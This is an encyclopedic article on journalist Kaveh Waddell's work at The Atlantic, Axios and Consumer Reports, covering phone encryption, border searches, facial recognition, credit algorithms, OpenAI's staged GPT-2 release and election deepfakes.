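# Kaveh Waddell's technology journalism at The Atlantic, Axios and Consumer Reports

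## Waddell's career, employers and colleagues

Kaveh Waddell is an American journalist who has covered technology since the mid-2010s. He began by covering government policy in Washington, then reported on privacy and surveillance at The Atlantic, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics at Axios, and later investigated companies for Consumer Reports. He is now a co-founder and principal of Verso, a San Francisco consultancy that builds AI tools for newsrooms and nonprofits.

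Waddell's employers wanted very different kinds of writing. At The Atlantic, he wrote conventional magazine articles, each reporting on one subject. Axios wanted short, bulleted items, which colleagues often wrote together. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, gave him the means to gather his own evidence. Waddell's own views on AI are harder to identify in his Axios items, because they have little space for argument and give much of it to other people's arguments.

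### National Journal, The Atlantic and Beirut

Waddell started his career in Washington, where he covered technology policy for National Journal, according to his biography in the John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships' *JSK names U.S. journalism fellows for 2023-2024*. National Journal reports on Congress and federal policy. His archive at Defense One, a site on military affairs, includes stories on a Senate cybersecurity bill, the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records, and President Obama's call for drone rules after a drone crashed near the White House. His biographies give no starting date, but the crash happened in January 2015, so he was reporting in Washington by then.

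Waddell probably stayed within the same company when he moved to The Atlantic. A career summary from the National Academy of Public Administration places NationalJournal.com under Atlantic Media, which also published The Atlantic. Later biographies, including *Kaveh Waddell* from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, call him a former staff writer at the magazine. But The Atlantic's masthead listed him as an associate editor, separately from its staff writers, and GovExec's *Author Archive*, which collects reprints of his Atlantic stories, gives the same title. The difference hardly matters for his work, since he reported under his own byline either way.

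Waddell's biographies do not give the date he joined The Atlantic, so his time there has to be inferred from other evidence. The masthead lists Jeffrey Goldberg as editor in chief, a post he took up in October 2016, so Waddell was on the staff at some point after that. One of the GovExec reprints covers the National Security Agency's decision, announced at the end of April 2017, to stop collecting Americans' emails that merely mention a foreign intelligence target, so Waddell was still writing for the magazine that spring. His biographies agree that he covered privacy and surveillance, and the John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships add that he concentrated on the harm surveillance does to marginalised groups.

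He then spent a year as a freelance reporter in Beirut. Axios described him in August 2018 as just back, so the year began in roughly the summer of 2017. He wrote there about a secret effort to map Lebanon's disappearing civil war graves and about a small group of cyclists in a capital dominated by cars. On his personal site, *Hi, I'm Kaveh*, he keeps these dispatches separate from his work on technology, privacy and surveillance. In 2018 he also held an AI fellowship at the National Press Foundation, which trains journalists. The fellowship is the earliest mention of AI in his published biographies.

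### Axios Future under Steve LeVine

Axios is an American news company that launched on 18 January 2017, with email newsletters a central part of its plans. Owen (2017), covering the launch for Nieman Lab, Harvard's site on the news business, reported that the company hoped to use Facebook to reach serious news readers who might not subscribe to its newsletters. Axios calls its house style "Smart Brevity", and many issues of its newsletters open with a word count and an estimated reading time.

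The newsletter Waddell joined was originally called Future of Work. Axios (2017) announced it as a weekly letter and a stream of stories on what robots and AI would do to jobs, with Walmart as launch sponsor and Steve LeVine as editor. LeVine came from the business news site Quartz, where he had been Washington correspondent. Before that he had spent 18 years reporting from the former Soviet Union, Pakistan and the Philippines, and had written books on Caspian oil, Putin's Russia and the lithium-ion battery. He told Talking Biz News, which covers business journalism, that the shift to automation was at least as big a story as the Soviet collapse or the rise of al-Qaeda.

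Waddell inherited that focus. In the newsletter's first issue, on 4 June, Axios (2017) asked whether inventors and business owners would keep creating jobs faster than machines took them, as in earlier waves of automation, or whether much of society would end up without work. The newsletter still had its old name in the 4 April issue (Axios, 2018). By August it had become Axios Future, came out twice a week, and covered science, cities, geopolitics and sport as well as work.

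On 12 August Axios (2018) told subscribers that its Future newsletter would come out five days a week from 3 September and that two reporters were joining LeVine. Waddell would cover AI and robotics and their effects on people and politics. Erica Pandey, who had been writing about China on the Axios newsdesk, would cover e-commerce, including Amazon and Alibaba. Waddell had already written much of that issue, including the two lead items, on whether computer scientists should be held responsible for harm their papers might do, and a closing note about nearly walking into a delivery robot in Berkeley on his way back to Axios's San Francisco office.

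Biographies from Waddell's Verso years credit him with launching the AI beat at Axios. This wording appears on Verso's website and in Hacks/Hackers' *Listening at Scale* (2026), the listing for a workshop he taught. LeVine's announcement supports a narrower claim. Waddell seems to have been the first reporter whom Future assigned to AI as a full beat, but AI had been part of the newsletter's subject since its first issue, and LeVine presented the two appointments as a way to dig deeper into trends it already followed.

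The way the team shared credit makes it harder to tell who wrote what. LeVine addressed readers in the first person and marked his colleagues' contributions with phrases such as "Kaveh writes". Some items had two authors. On 1 March, Axios (2019) led with a piece by "Steve and Kaveh" on record robot installations in American factories and new university centres for AI. An unlabelled "I" in these weekday editions is normally LeVine's, and a judgement in a jointly written item belongs to both men.

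The five-day schedule lasted a year. On 19 August, Axios (2019) announced that LeVine was in his last week and that Future would return to two days a week from 9 September, because readers had said overwhelmingly that they wanted less of it. In his final edition, sent on 23 August (Axios 2019), LeVine returned to the question he had started with. He wrote that robots had so far destroyed many more jobs than they had created, but that this was not inevitable. He quoted the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued that firms and governments choose how much to invest in replacing workers and how much in helping them. LeVine then handed the newsletter to Waddell and Pandey. His Axios author page, *Steve LeVine*, lists no stories after August 2019.

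### Waddell's Saturday editions

Pandey took Wednesdays and Waddell took Saturdays, as Waddell explained on 14 September in the second edition on the new schedule (Axios, 2019). One of Pandey's editions, on 25 September, referred readers to Waddell as Future's "Saturday author" (Axios, 2019). There were fifteen Saturdays between mid-September and his departure just before Christmas, so he wrote at most fifteen of these issues. The first-person voice is plainly his in these issues, unlike in the rest of his Axios work. He also had some room to report in person, and the 14 September issue drew on visits to a venture capital firm, a motion-capture studio and a research centre in New York.

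He had little room for anything else. That issue ran to 1,459 words across five items, an average of fewer than 300 each. Bold labels divided the items into set parts: why the news matters, what the other side thinks, and what the bottom line is. Readers can use the labels to find each kind of claim, but they can't always tell from them whose claim it is.

His last issue, which Axios (2019) sent on 21 December, is a good example. In one item, Ari Waldman, a law professor at New York University, argued that companies were responding to new privacy laws with paperwork instead of real protection. Under "The other side", Waddell quoted Al Gidari, a veteran privacy lawyer, who replied that internal assessments work, because companies face prosecution if they fail. The item is balanced until its bottom line, which says without attribution that vague, toothless laws and weakened agencies have left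 enforcement to the companies. A reader can fairly take this judgement as Waddell's own, though it is close to what Waldman had told him.

Axios writers used another label, "My thought bubble", for personal comment, and it is the surest guide to Waddell's opinions in his own editions. In the same issue, Joann Muller, who covered transport for Axios, reported on a study of drivers who grow careless with driver-assistance systems, and Waddell used the label to add a short warning about trusting algorithms too much.

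He told readers in that issue that he was leaving for something new in January and that Pandey would carry on. His Axios author page, *Kaveh Waddell*, lists no stories after that day.

### Bryan Walsh and the end of Axios Future

The newsletter's next named author was Bryan Walsh, who had spent more than 15 years at Time magazine and then helped launch OneZero, a technology publication. On 26 February, more than nine weeks after Waddell signed off, Axios (2020) welcomed readers to "the new Axios Future" with a writer who was taking over as their guide. According to the podcast OnePitch (2021), Walsh joined Axios that month. The record does not show that he edited Waddell or wrote with him.

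Future kept coming out in between. The issue that Axios (2020) published on Saturday 11 January does not name its author, who wrote the lead item with Alison Snyder, the managing editor. It mentions neither Waddell nor Walsh. The greetings that opened Axios (2020) on 18 January and the issues of 25 January and 5 February do not mention them either. Pandey is the most likely author of all four issues, since Waddell had named her as the person who would continue the newsletter.

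In his last edition, LeVine had recommended Walsh's book *End Times*, about supervolcanoes, asteroids and other ways humanity might die out. Walsh's first issue set out four themes: emerging technology, work, geopolitics and climate change. He wrote the newsletter until 22 December 2021, when Axios (2021) closed it and moved subscribers to a new one called What's Next. In that last issue he thanked his editor, Snyder, who had also worked with Waddell, co-writing the lead item of his final issue. Walsh later left Axios as well, Talking Biz News reported.

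### Consumer Reports

Waddell did not name his next job in his farewell, and his biographies do not give the date he joined Consumer Reports. The organisation publicised one of his investigations in December 2021, which indicates he was there by then, and he was certainly there by the time he won his Stanford fellowship in 2023.

Consumer Reports is an American nonprofit, founded in 1936, that tests and rates products. According to the *Consumer Reports* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, it has more than five million members, anonymously buys its test products in shops and refuses traditional advertising. The advertising rule is useful to a reporter who investigates companies, because the publication does not rely on them for advertising revenue. Waddell worked in its Digital Lab, which examines privacy, security and fairness in digital products.

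Waddell's methods changed more than his subjects when he moved from Axios to Consumer Reports. He had mostly reported other people's research at Axios, such as Waldman's interviews with privacy staff, but at Consumer Reports he worked from documents, data and tests. His best-known project there examined how Amazon's warehouses affect the communities around them. Consumer Reports featured it in the Digital Lab's notes for December 2021, and in 2022 it was a finalist for a Deadline Club award and the Livingston Award, a national prize for young journalists. The project also moved him somewhat away from software, and by 2023 his official biography listed environmental justice alongside digital rights as a main concern.

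Sources describe his role there differently. The 2023 fellowship announcement calls him an investigative journalist, while the Verso-era biographies describe him as leading technology investigations. The two descriptions are compatible, but the more senior one comes from his own company's site and a speaker's biography. He left sometime between the announcement and the biographies that list the job as a past position.

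### Stanford and Verso

The John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships bring working journalists to Stanford University for ten months. Waddell's class ran from September 2023 to June 2024 and had nine fellows from the United States and seven from other countries. Each received a $95,000 stipend and help with housing, and could sit in on Stanford classes. Besides studying, fellows are expected to develop and test solutions to problems in journalism and to document their work publicly. The problems this class had already begun to work on included how generative AI might help or harm newsrooms.

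Waddell's biographies list a second Stanford fellowship for the same year, at the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). This was probably part of the same appointment, since Stanford HAI (2019) had announced annual fellowships that it sponsors jointly with the Knight programme. The first two holders spent the usual ten months on campus.

Waddell built Verso during that year with another Knight fellow, Patrick Swanson, who had founded and led the social media team at Austria's largest newsroom. They have not published a founding date. The earliest post on Verso's blog, dated 9 September 2024, about three months after the fellowship ended, announces a browser extension with experimental AI tools for journalists.

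Verso makes its money from consulting. It designs AI products, advises managers on AI policy and runs training workshops, including a 12-week course in Vienna. In March 2026 it was recruiting for a media leadership training programme that it runs with WAN-IFRA and Better Leaders Lab. That May, Hacks/Hackers listed Verso's clients as including the German broadcaster ZDF, the Scandinavian media group Schibsted, Stanford and Axios, where Waddell once reported on AI.

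## Surveillance, encryption and automated scoring at The Atlantic

Waddell was writing for The Atlantic by February 2016, and he published often on phones, police, border agents and lenders until he left for Beirut in 2017. Three sites for government readers, Defense One, Nextgov and Government Executive, reprinted many of these articles, sometimes under new headlines. Most of the articles are short news pieces about a court filing, a report or a set of statistics, and lawyers and civil liberties advocates supply most of the arguments. Waddell's own opinion tends to show when he explains why a document matters.

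### Locked phones

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 2014 Apple began automatically encrypting everything stored on an iPhone, which put emails, photographs and location records out of reach of anyone without the password, according to The New York Review of Books. Apple could not read the data either. Police with a warrant could seize a phone and still be unable to read its contents. James Comey, then director of the FBI, called this problem "going dark".

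Guessing the passcode is one way around a phone's encryption. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, which a computer can try quickly if nothing stops it. But the iPhone used by Syed Farook, one of the attackers in the December 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, would be wiped after ten wrong guesses, SC Media's *Ready to Rumble* reported. The FBI therefore asked a court to make Apple write a special operating system with key security features turned off. Apple replied that the order was unlawful and would weaken the security of all its devices, according to a summary by EPIC, a privacy group.

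Comey had said the legal question was "quite narrow" and concerned one phone. Waddell questioned this in a February 2016 article that Defense One reprinted as *The FBI's War on Phones Is Bigger Than You Think*. A judge had just unsealed a letter in which Apple's lawyer listed 12 other devices that federal investigators wanted the company's help with. All 12 requests relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that courts had used to make a telephone company assist with wiretaps. The Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, had another 175 iPhones waiting and said he would "absolutely" seek help with them if the government won.

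Waddell called the pending requests "a logjam waiting to break". He thought the government had probably chosen to fight in public over San Bernardino because terrorism gave it the strongest case. This was close to Apple's argument, and the list of 12 came from Apple's lawyer, but Vance, who wanted the phones opened, gave a figure that supports the same conclusion. Waddell's argument is weaker on how far one ruling would have carried over to the other cases. In a parallel case in Brooklyn, the FBI wanted Apple to extract data from a phone with an outdated operating system, whereas in San Bernardino it wanted Apple to write new software. Waddell noted the difference but didn't consider whether a judge might treat the two demands differently.

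Waddell also gave the FBI's side. Comey argued that the bureau had a duty to follow every lead in a national security investigation, and a Pew Research poll found that most Americans wanted Apple to comply. The San Bernardino case never set the precedent the two sides were fighting over, because the FBI paid for a technique that got past the phone's security.

### Fingerprints and passcodes

Investigators can also try to make the owner open the phone. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, but it covers only "testimonial" evidence. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the Supreme Court's test is whether a communication discloses "the contents of an individual's mind". Police can make a suspect give blood or a handwriting sample because neither requires revealing a thought.

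In 2014 a Virginia judge, Steven Frucci, applied this distinction to phones. He ruled that giving a fingerprint was like giving a DNA sample, while a passcode was knowledge a defendant could keep to himself, according to Biometric Update's *Court orders defendant to provide fingerprint to unlock phone in criminal case*. The owner's protection therefore depends on how the phone is unlocked, even though police get the same messages and photographs either way.

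Waddell wrote about compelled phone unlocking in May 2016, in an article that Nextgov reprinted as *Police Can Force You to Use Your Fingerprint to Unlock Your Phone* (2016). That February, 45 minutes after a court sentenced a woman for identity theft, a federal judge in Los Angeles had signed a warrant letting officers press her finger to her iPhone. Thomas Fox-Brewster of Forbes, who discovered the warrant, had found no earlier federal example in hundreds of court documents.

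Waddell suggested that the hurry may have had a technical cause. At the time, an iPhone accepted fingerprints only within a 48-hour window and required the passcode after that or after a restart. An owner could therefore gain the stronger legal protection by switching the phone off. Christopher Soghoian, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told him that a fingerprint combined with a long passcode had been a good balance of convenience and security until courts began compelling fingerprints. Waddell quoted no prosecutor in response. The article's subheading also stated without qualification that police can't force people to give up a passcode, whereas Paul Hastings says only that the government "may not be able to".

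The rule on fingerprints is less certain now than when Waddell wrote. In January 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled in United States v. Brown that police had violated a man's Fifth Amendment rights by making him unlock his phone (Arnold & Porter, *When Your Fingers Do the Talking*, 2025). Nobody disputed that police had compelled him, or that opening the phone incriminated him by linking him to its contents. The court decided that he had also communicated something to police by showing them how to open it.

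Other courts disagree. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that a compelled fingerprint was not testimonial, according to Lexipol, which advises police departments. The US Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2018, and Ormsbee (2025) still treats the question as unresolved in *Opening Pandora's Phone*. Waddell had gone on to ask whether police could unlock a phone with its owner's face, in an article about Apple's Face ID in GovExec's Nextgov archive.

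### Phone searches at the border

US border agents can search a phone without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment normally protects people from unreasonable searches, but US courts allow a broad exception for travellers entering the country. Waddell wrote several articles about the exception in early 2017, when the new homeland security secretary, John Kelly, was considering turning away visitors who refused to hand over their passwords.

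The most detailed of them, Government Executive's *A NASA Engineer Was Required to Unlock his Phone at the Border* (2017), is about Sidd Bikkannavar, an American-born engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He landed in Houston on 31 January after a solar-car race in Chile. He belonged to Global Entry, a programme for travellers who have already passed a background check, but a customs agent took him aside and asked for his phone's passcode. Bikkannavar objected that the phone belonged to the laboratory and that he had a duty to protect its contents. The agent had given him a form that called cooperation "mandatory" and warned that the government could seize the device. Bikkannavar gave in, and the agent wrote the code on a notepad.

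Bikkannavar got the phone back after about half an hour. The agent told him officers had run "algorithms" on it to look for threats and had found none. Bikkannavar assumed they had copied its contents, but neither he nor Waddell could confirm it. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) declined to discuss the incident and said its officers enforce more than 400 laws for 40 other agencies. In its form, CBP promised not to keep copies of a seized device's information without probable cause. In another article from the same period, Waddell reported that some data from customs searches can stay in a government database for 75 years.

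Bikkannavar's case was unusual, as he pointed out. He said he had given up his own privacy to the government long ago because of his work, but the friends and relatives whose information was on the phone had not. His story shows what a search can involve but not how common searches are.

In April 2017 CBP published figures showing that agents had searched the devices of 8,503 travellers in the 2015 fiscal year, 19,033 in 2016, and nearly 15,000 in the first six months of 2017. Waddell's article, Defense One's *The Steady Rise of Digital Border Searches* (2017), projected about 30,000 for the full year and called that an increase of one-third, though it would be an increase of about 58%. The projection was close to the final count of 30,200, according to Crowell & Moring's *Searches of Electronic Devices at the Border Increase Nearly 60 Percent* (2018). Waddell also noted that searches were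 still rare, at about eight in every 100,000 travellers.

CBP told Waddell that the rise reflected "current threat information" and wouldn't elaborate. When he asked for a case that a search had helped solve, a spokesperson described a man whom agents had stopped at the Canadian border, travelling with a 13-year-old girl whose phone held texts suggesting a sexual relationship. Senator Ron Wyden had written to Kelly that indiscriminate searches "distract CBP from its core mission", and he and Senator Rand Paul had just introduced a bill to require warrants. The Canadian case doesn't really answer Wyden's complaint, since the agents seem to have had a specific reason for suspicion and Wyden was objecting to searches without one. CBP issued a new directive on device searches in January 2018, its first since 2009.

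### Who can afford privacy, and whose face police can search

In March 2016, Waddell argued in *Encryption Is a Luxury*, which Nextgov reprinted as *Smartphone Encryption is a Luxury*, that encryption protected Apple's customers far better than it protected most other Americans. About 53% of the 198.5 million smartphone owners in the United States used Android phones, according to the research company comScore, and most Android phones did not encrypt their stored data. Police with forensic tools could read everything on such a phone. Its standard messaging services weren't encrypted from sender to recipient either, so the companies carrying the messages could give them to police.

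Price explained much of the gap. Apple's cheapest new iPhone cost $400, while some new Android phones cost $30 and had hardware too slow to encrypt and decrypt data continuously. Google, which designs Android, had begun to require encryption on new devices but exempted the slower ones. Waddell also cited a 2013 Pew survey in which richer and better-educated people were more likely to own iPhones and African Americans were more likely to use Android. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Maryland, told him that low-income people and African Americans also faced the most government surveillance in their daily lives. Soghoian called the result a "digital-security divide".

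Waddell accepted the argument, concluding that people who could afford only the cheapest phones were the most vulnerable to surveillance and the most likely to be watched. The figures on phones support the first claim reasonably well, although the Pew survey was three years old. The second depends on Gilman's expertise, as the article has no numbers on who is watched. Waddell credited Google with some efforts to improve security, including a prototype called Project Vault that would encrypt data on existing phones, but the company wouldn't say whether or when it would release Vault.

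Waddell's *Half of American Adults Are in Police Facial-Recognition Databases* (Nextgov, October 2016) covered a year-long investigation by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. The center's researchers filed more than 100 freedom-of-information requests and found that police could run facial-recognition searches on more than 117 million American adults, roughly half the total. The article also explained why so many innocent people were included. The software compares a face in a surveillance image with photographs of known people and estimates how likely each match is. It can identify only people whose photographs are on file, so a useful database needs millions of pictures. In the FBI's network, 80% of the photographs showed people who were not criminals.

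He told American readers that they had a 50% chance of being in one of these databases. This is a national average, and each reader's odds depended heavily on where they lived. The Georgetown researchers counted at least 26 states that let police search driver's licence and ID photographs, or request such searches. A licensed driver in one of those states was very likely to be in a searchable database, while someone elsewhere who had never been arrested might not be.

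Facial-recognition software had also performed worse on Black Americans' faces, which made it more likely to pick out an innocent person as a suspect. Police arrested Black Americans at disproportionately high rates, so they were overrepresented in the databases of booking photographs used for matching. The two effects compound, because more comparisons give a less accurate system more chances to be wrong.

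Waddell didn't quote any police department defending itself, but he named three that the researchers considered responsible. Seattle had banned the scanning of live video, San Diego had sought legislative approval, and San Francisco had written accuracy requirements into its contracts. Only five states had any law on police use of facial recognition. He called the worst case "patently absurd": the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had loaded every Honduran driver's licence photograph and mugshot into its database. Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up* records that a Maryland legislator responded to the findings with a bill to regulate the technology.

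### Credit scores and other people's debts

In December 2016 Waddell turned from police to lenders in *How Algorithms Can Bring Down Minorities' Credit Scores*, published by Nextgov. Kreditech, a German lender, asked applicants for information from their social networks, and its finance chief had said that a connection to someone who had repaid a loan was "usually a good indicator". In India and Russia, the credit-scoring company FICO was working with Lenddo, a start-up that checked whether applicants were in touch with reliable borrowers. Waddell acknowledged that people with no credit history might get loans that banks would otherwise refuse.

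He was concerned that these systems could disadvantage a racial group without using race. Suppose a lender has no record of its borrowers' race, but finds from its past loans that people whose friends had defaulted were somewhat more likely to default themselves. Two people apply, one Black and one white, with the same income and no missed payments. People tend to have friends who live nearby and are of the same race, and a 2007 Federal Reserve report had found that Black and Hispanic Americans had lower credit scores than white and Asian Americans. The Black applicant is therefore more likely to have a friend with a poor repayment record, and so more likely to get the lower score. Leaving race out of the data doesn't prevent this, because the list of friends contains much of the same information.

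Statisticians call such a stand-in a proxy, and it need not involve friends. Marketplace's *Credit scores and the bias behind them* (2022) gives the example of convenience-store purchases. Schmidt, of the firm SolasAI, said these might point to risky borrowers in the white suburbs. In a dense city, where people of all incomes shop at corner stores, the same measure would also lower the scores of creditworthy residents, many of them poor or people of colour. At Consumer Reports, Waddell later investigated a related problem in medical algorithms.

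American law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, and Waddell thought data about social networks could let them get around the law. Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, told him enforcement was "the Wild West in some respects" and would probably weaken under Donald Trump, who had just won the presidency. But Waddell named no American lender that scored people by their friends. His examples were a German company and a partnership working in India and Russia, so his article is best read as a warning about what American lenders might do.

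*The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, English and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft based on linked government and credit records, found lower credit scores among Black Americans and people from low-income families. But the scores understated how much more often these groups later fell behind on loans, so bias in the scoring algorithms did not appear to explain the gaps. This evidence concerns how well scores predict repayment for whole groups, while Waddell's complaint was partly about individuals. A score that is accurate on average can still penalise a careful borrower for a friend's debts.

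## AI research, deepfakes and trust in machines at Axios

At The Atlantic, Waddell wrote mostly about police, border agents and lenders who used technology on people. After he joined the Axios Future newsletter in August 2018, he wrote more about the researchers who build such technology, starting with whether they should publish everything they discover.

### Publishing dangerous research

Computer scientists have traditionally published dual-use research, which can serve both helpful and harmful ends, like any other work. In the Axios issue of 12 August 2018, Waddell reported that a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body with dozens of academic journals, wanted to change this. It proposed that peer reviewers check whether authors had adequately considered the harm their papers might do.

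Some researchers thought this was pointless. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral candidate at the University of Technology Sydney, told Waddell that "bad guys" could always misuse new technology and that researchers couldn't control them. His objection doesn't quite answer the proposal, which only asked authors to think about misuse. A commenter on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, made the better objection that engineers aren't philosophers and lack the tools for this kind of judgement. That would also apply to most of the peer reviewers, who would have been engineers themselves.

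The proposal's supporters disagreed about what to do with a dangerous paper. Brent Hecht, a Northwestern University professor who co-wrote the proposal, thought researchers should still publish it, along with a discussion of technologies or policies that could reduce the harm. Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at the research lab OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought researchers should withhold some work in rare cases. Scharre suggested withholding a harmful finding that is hard to discover but easy to reproduce, since others are unlikely to make the discovery soon but could readily copy it once it was published. Clark admitted that secrecy would slow research down, but thought it was worthwhile.

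Waddell didn't take a side. He noted that nuclear, military and intelligence researchers already keep much of their work secret, which makes the idea seem less radical but doesn't show that it would suit computer science.

An unsigned item in the Axios issue of 27 November 2018 reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley would keep most of its results internal by default. MIRI feared that open publishing could speed up the creation of a superintelligent machine that nobody could control. Clark welcomed the decision, if only because other researchers could learn from the consequences.

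### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it, and said it would not release the most capable version. Waddell called GPT-2 "supercharged autocomplete". It repeatedly added a likely next word to the text, using patterns from an enormous amount of writing on the internet, and had no way to tell facts from lies.

OpenAI let reporters try GPT-2, and Axios published the result in its issue of 15 February 2019. Waddell typed in two sentences from a real Axios story about the Pentagon's AI strategy, and GPT-2 wrote the rest on its first attempt. Axios added bold type and bullet points but did not change the words. The story included invented quotations from the strategy document, a made-up link to a related article, and testimony to a Senate committee by Defense Secretary James Mattis, who had left office weeks earlier. It reads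 like a routine news item. A single attempt is little evidence of how often GPT-2 wrote this well, and Waddell told readers that its quality varied.

On 21 February 2019, he returned to OpenAI's decision in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*. OpenAI feared that someone could use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, and it wanted to establish a norm that researchers could keep some advances in the laboratory. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, compared AI researchers with the people who built Twitter and Facebook. He said the people behind those platforms hadn't considered that they might be changing how people in a democracy get information and argue, and that everyone was now suffering the consequences.

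Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed other researchers down without making anyone safer in the long run. OpenAI's own researchers admitted that GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of earlier work, so another lab could probably copy it fairly cheaply. But OpenAI argued that if others would soon have such programs, people needed a warning. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the dangers were too distant to justify withholding any research. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company Fast.ai, said OpenAI had done "the right thing", even if it had communicated the decision poorly.

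Waddell gave Howard the last word but also reported that the effort had "partly backfired". He took neither side in the article, saying in his own voice only that the question was urgent and the debate messy. He also wrote that no major research organisation was known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds before. That is true only if MIRI doesn't count as major, since his own newsletter had reported its policy of doing so in November.

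OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version about a twelfth of the full size. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, which supports Bowman's view that secrecy would not last, but nobody had publicly released a full-size equivalent. Two other developers of language models, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted similar staged releases, and this cooperation helped prolong the delay.

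In November 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had demonstrated that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this wasn't a case of actual misuse. The lack of misuse fits Anandkumar's opinion that the risks were distant, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because the public had only had the smaller versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark defended OpenAI's approach by arguing that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody had to create them.

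A more serious case came in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, which Amodei and Clark had helped to found after leaving OpenAI, issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). It announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The two companies told the US government and are not publishing their methods. The discovery fits Scharre's test better than GPT-2 did, since the weaknesses had always existed and were evidently hard to find. The statement also partly follows Hecht's approach by directing readers to a remedy, newer encryption standards that rest on different mathematics. GPT-2 had no comparable replacement.

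### Text as the next deepfake

A deepfake is AI-made media that passes as authentic. Most people used the word for video, but Waddell extended it to writing in Axios' *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (2019). He warned of fake news "at industrial scale", coordinated racist abuse and invented Amazon reviews. Aviv Ovadya, a misinformation researcher, gave him a reason to treat text as a separate danger. A text generator could be used to hold a different conversation with each target, while a forged video shows everyone the same fake.

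Waddell acknowledged that generated text was less convincing than generated images, which people often couldn't distinguish from photographs. Later research for OpenAI suggested that the gap was closing. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. However, a person had picked the better samples, so the figure measures what a propagandist could do with GPT-2's help rather than what the program could do alone.

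Waddell described a beneficial use of text generation in the Axios issue of 19 October 2019. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Intel had collected about 17,000 conversations from Reddit and Gab, a social network known for its lack of policing, and paid people to mark hate speech and write calming replies. They then used this material to train a program to write its own replies. Waddell recalled his earlier warnings and wrote that the project showed how the same technology "could instead be used for good". But he pointed out that the researchers had only asked people whether the replies seemed good, and hadn't tested whether they calmed anyone down. Even by that measure, people preferred the human replies more than two-thirds of the time.

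### Deepfakes in elections

In June 2019 Waddell asked presidential campaigns how they were preparing for fake videos, and reported the answers in *The 2020 campaigns aren't ready for deepfakes* (2019). Axios contacted all 24 Democratic campaigns and those of Donald Trump and his Republican challenger, William Weld. Ten replied, and none could name a specific step it had taken. The other 16 may have had plans they didn't want to discuss, so the headline slightly overstates the evidence.

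He has stronger evidence that nobody had accepted responsibility. Several Democratic campaigns said they relied on the Democratic National Committee, which said the job belonged to the campaigns. Julián Castro's campaign suggested the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The department referred Axios to the FBI, which said it investigates all types of foreign threats. A month later, in the Axios issue of 3 July, Waddell described the companies hoping to do the job. Their prices ranged from about $3,000 a year for a dashboard that tracks online chatter to $300,000 for monitoring, training and advice. A Democratic consultant told him that many were selling "snake oil".

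Experts had predicted a flood of deepfakes, but it hadn't arrived by October 2020, according to NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020). Selective editing and plain lies worked well enough. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, compared deepfakes to a bazooka and edited video to a slingshot, and said "it turns out the slingshot works". Waddell's June article had begun with a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that someone had slowed down to make her seem drunk, and he wrote that such basic alterations could work too. He also warned that candidates might dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

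By 2026 campaigns were making AI media themselves. Spending to promote AI-generated ads was more than 3,000 times higher than in the 2024 elections, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). An AI-generated ad isn't necessarily a deepfake, since a campaign can use AI for a cartoon or a stock image. But more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to a report covered in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). In 2019 Waddell had written about campaigns mainly as victims of fake media, and less about how they might use the technology.

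### Pornography and the duty of platforms

In October 2019, Waddell reported that 96% of deepfakes were nonconsensual pornography, nearly all of it targeting women. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami, traced the problem to the 1990s, when people began pasting celebrities' faces onto pornographic pictures and nobody stopped them. She blamed the platforms for exploiting fake content. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 protected platforms from lawsuits over what users posted, even if they moderated some of it.

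Franks was speaking at a conference of the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, where Waddell also sat on a panel. Waddell told readers he had argued there that platforms are "the first line of defense against viral forgeries". Facebook's human fact-checkers could be very slow and had recently taken more than a day and a half over one case, so much depended on what the company did in the meantime. The delay matches the one he had reported in June for the Pelosi video, which Facebook never took down.

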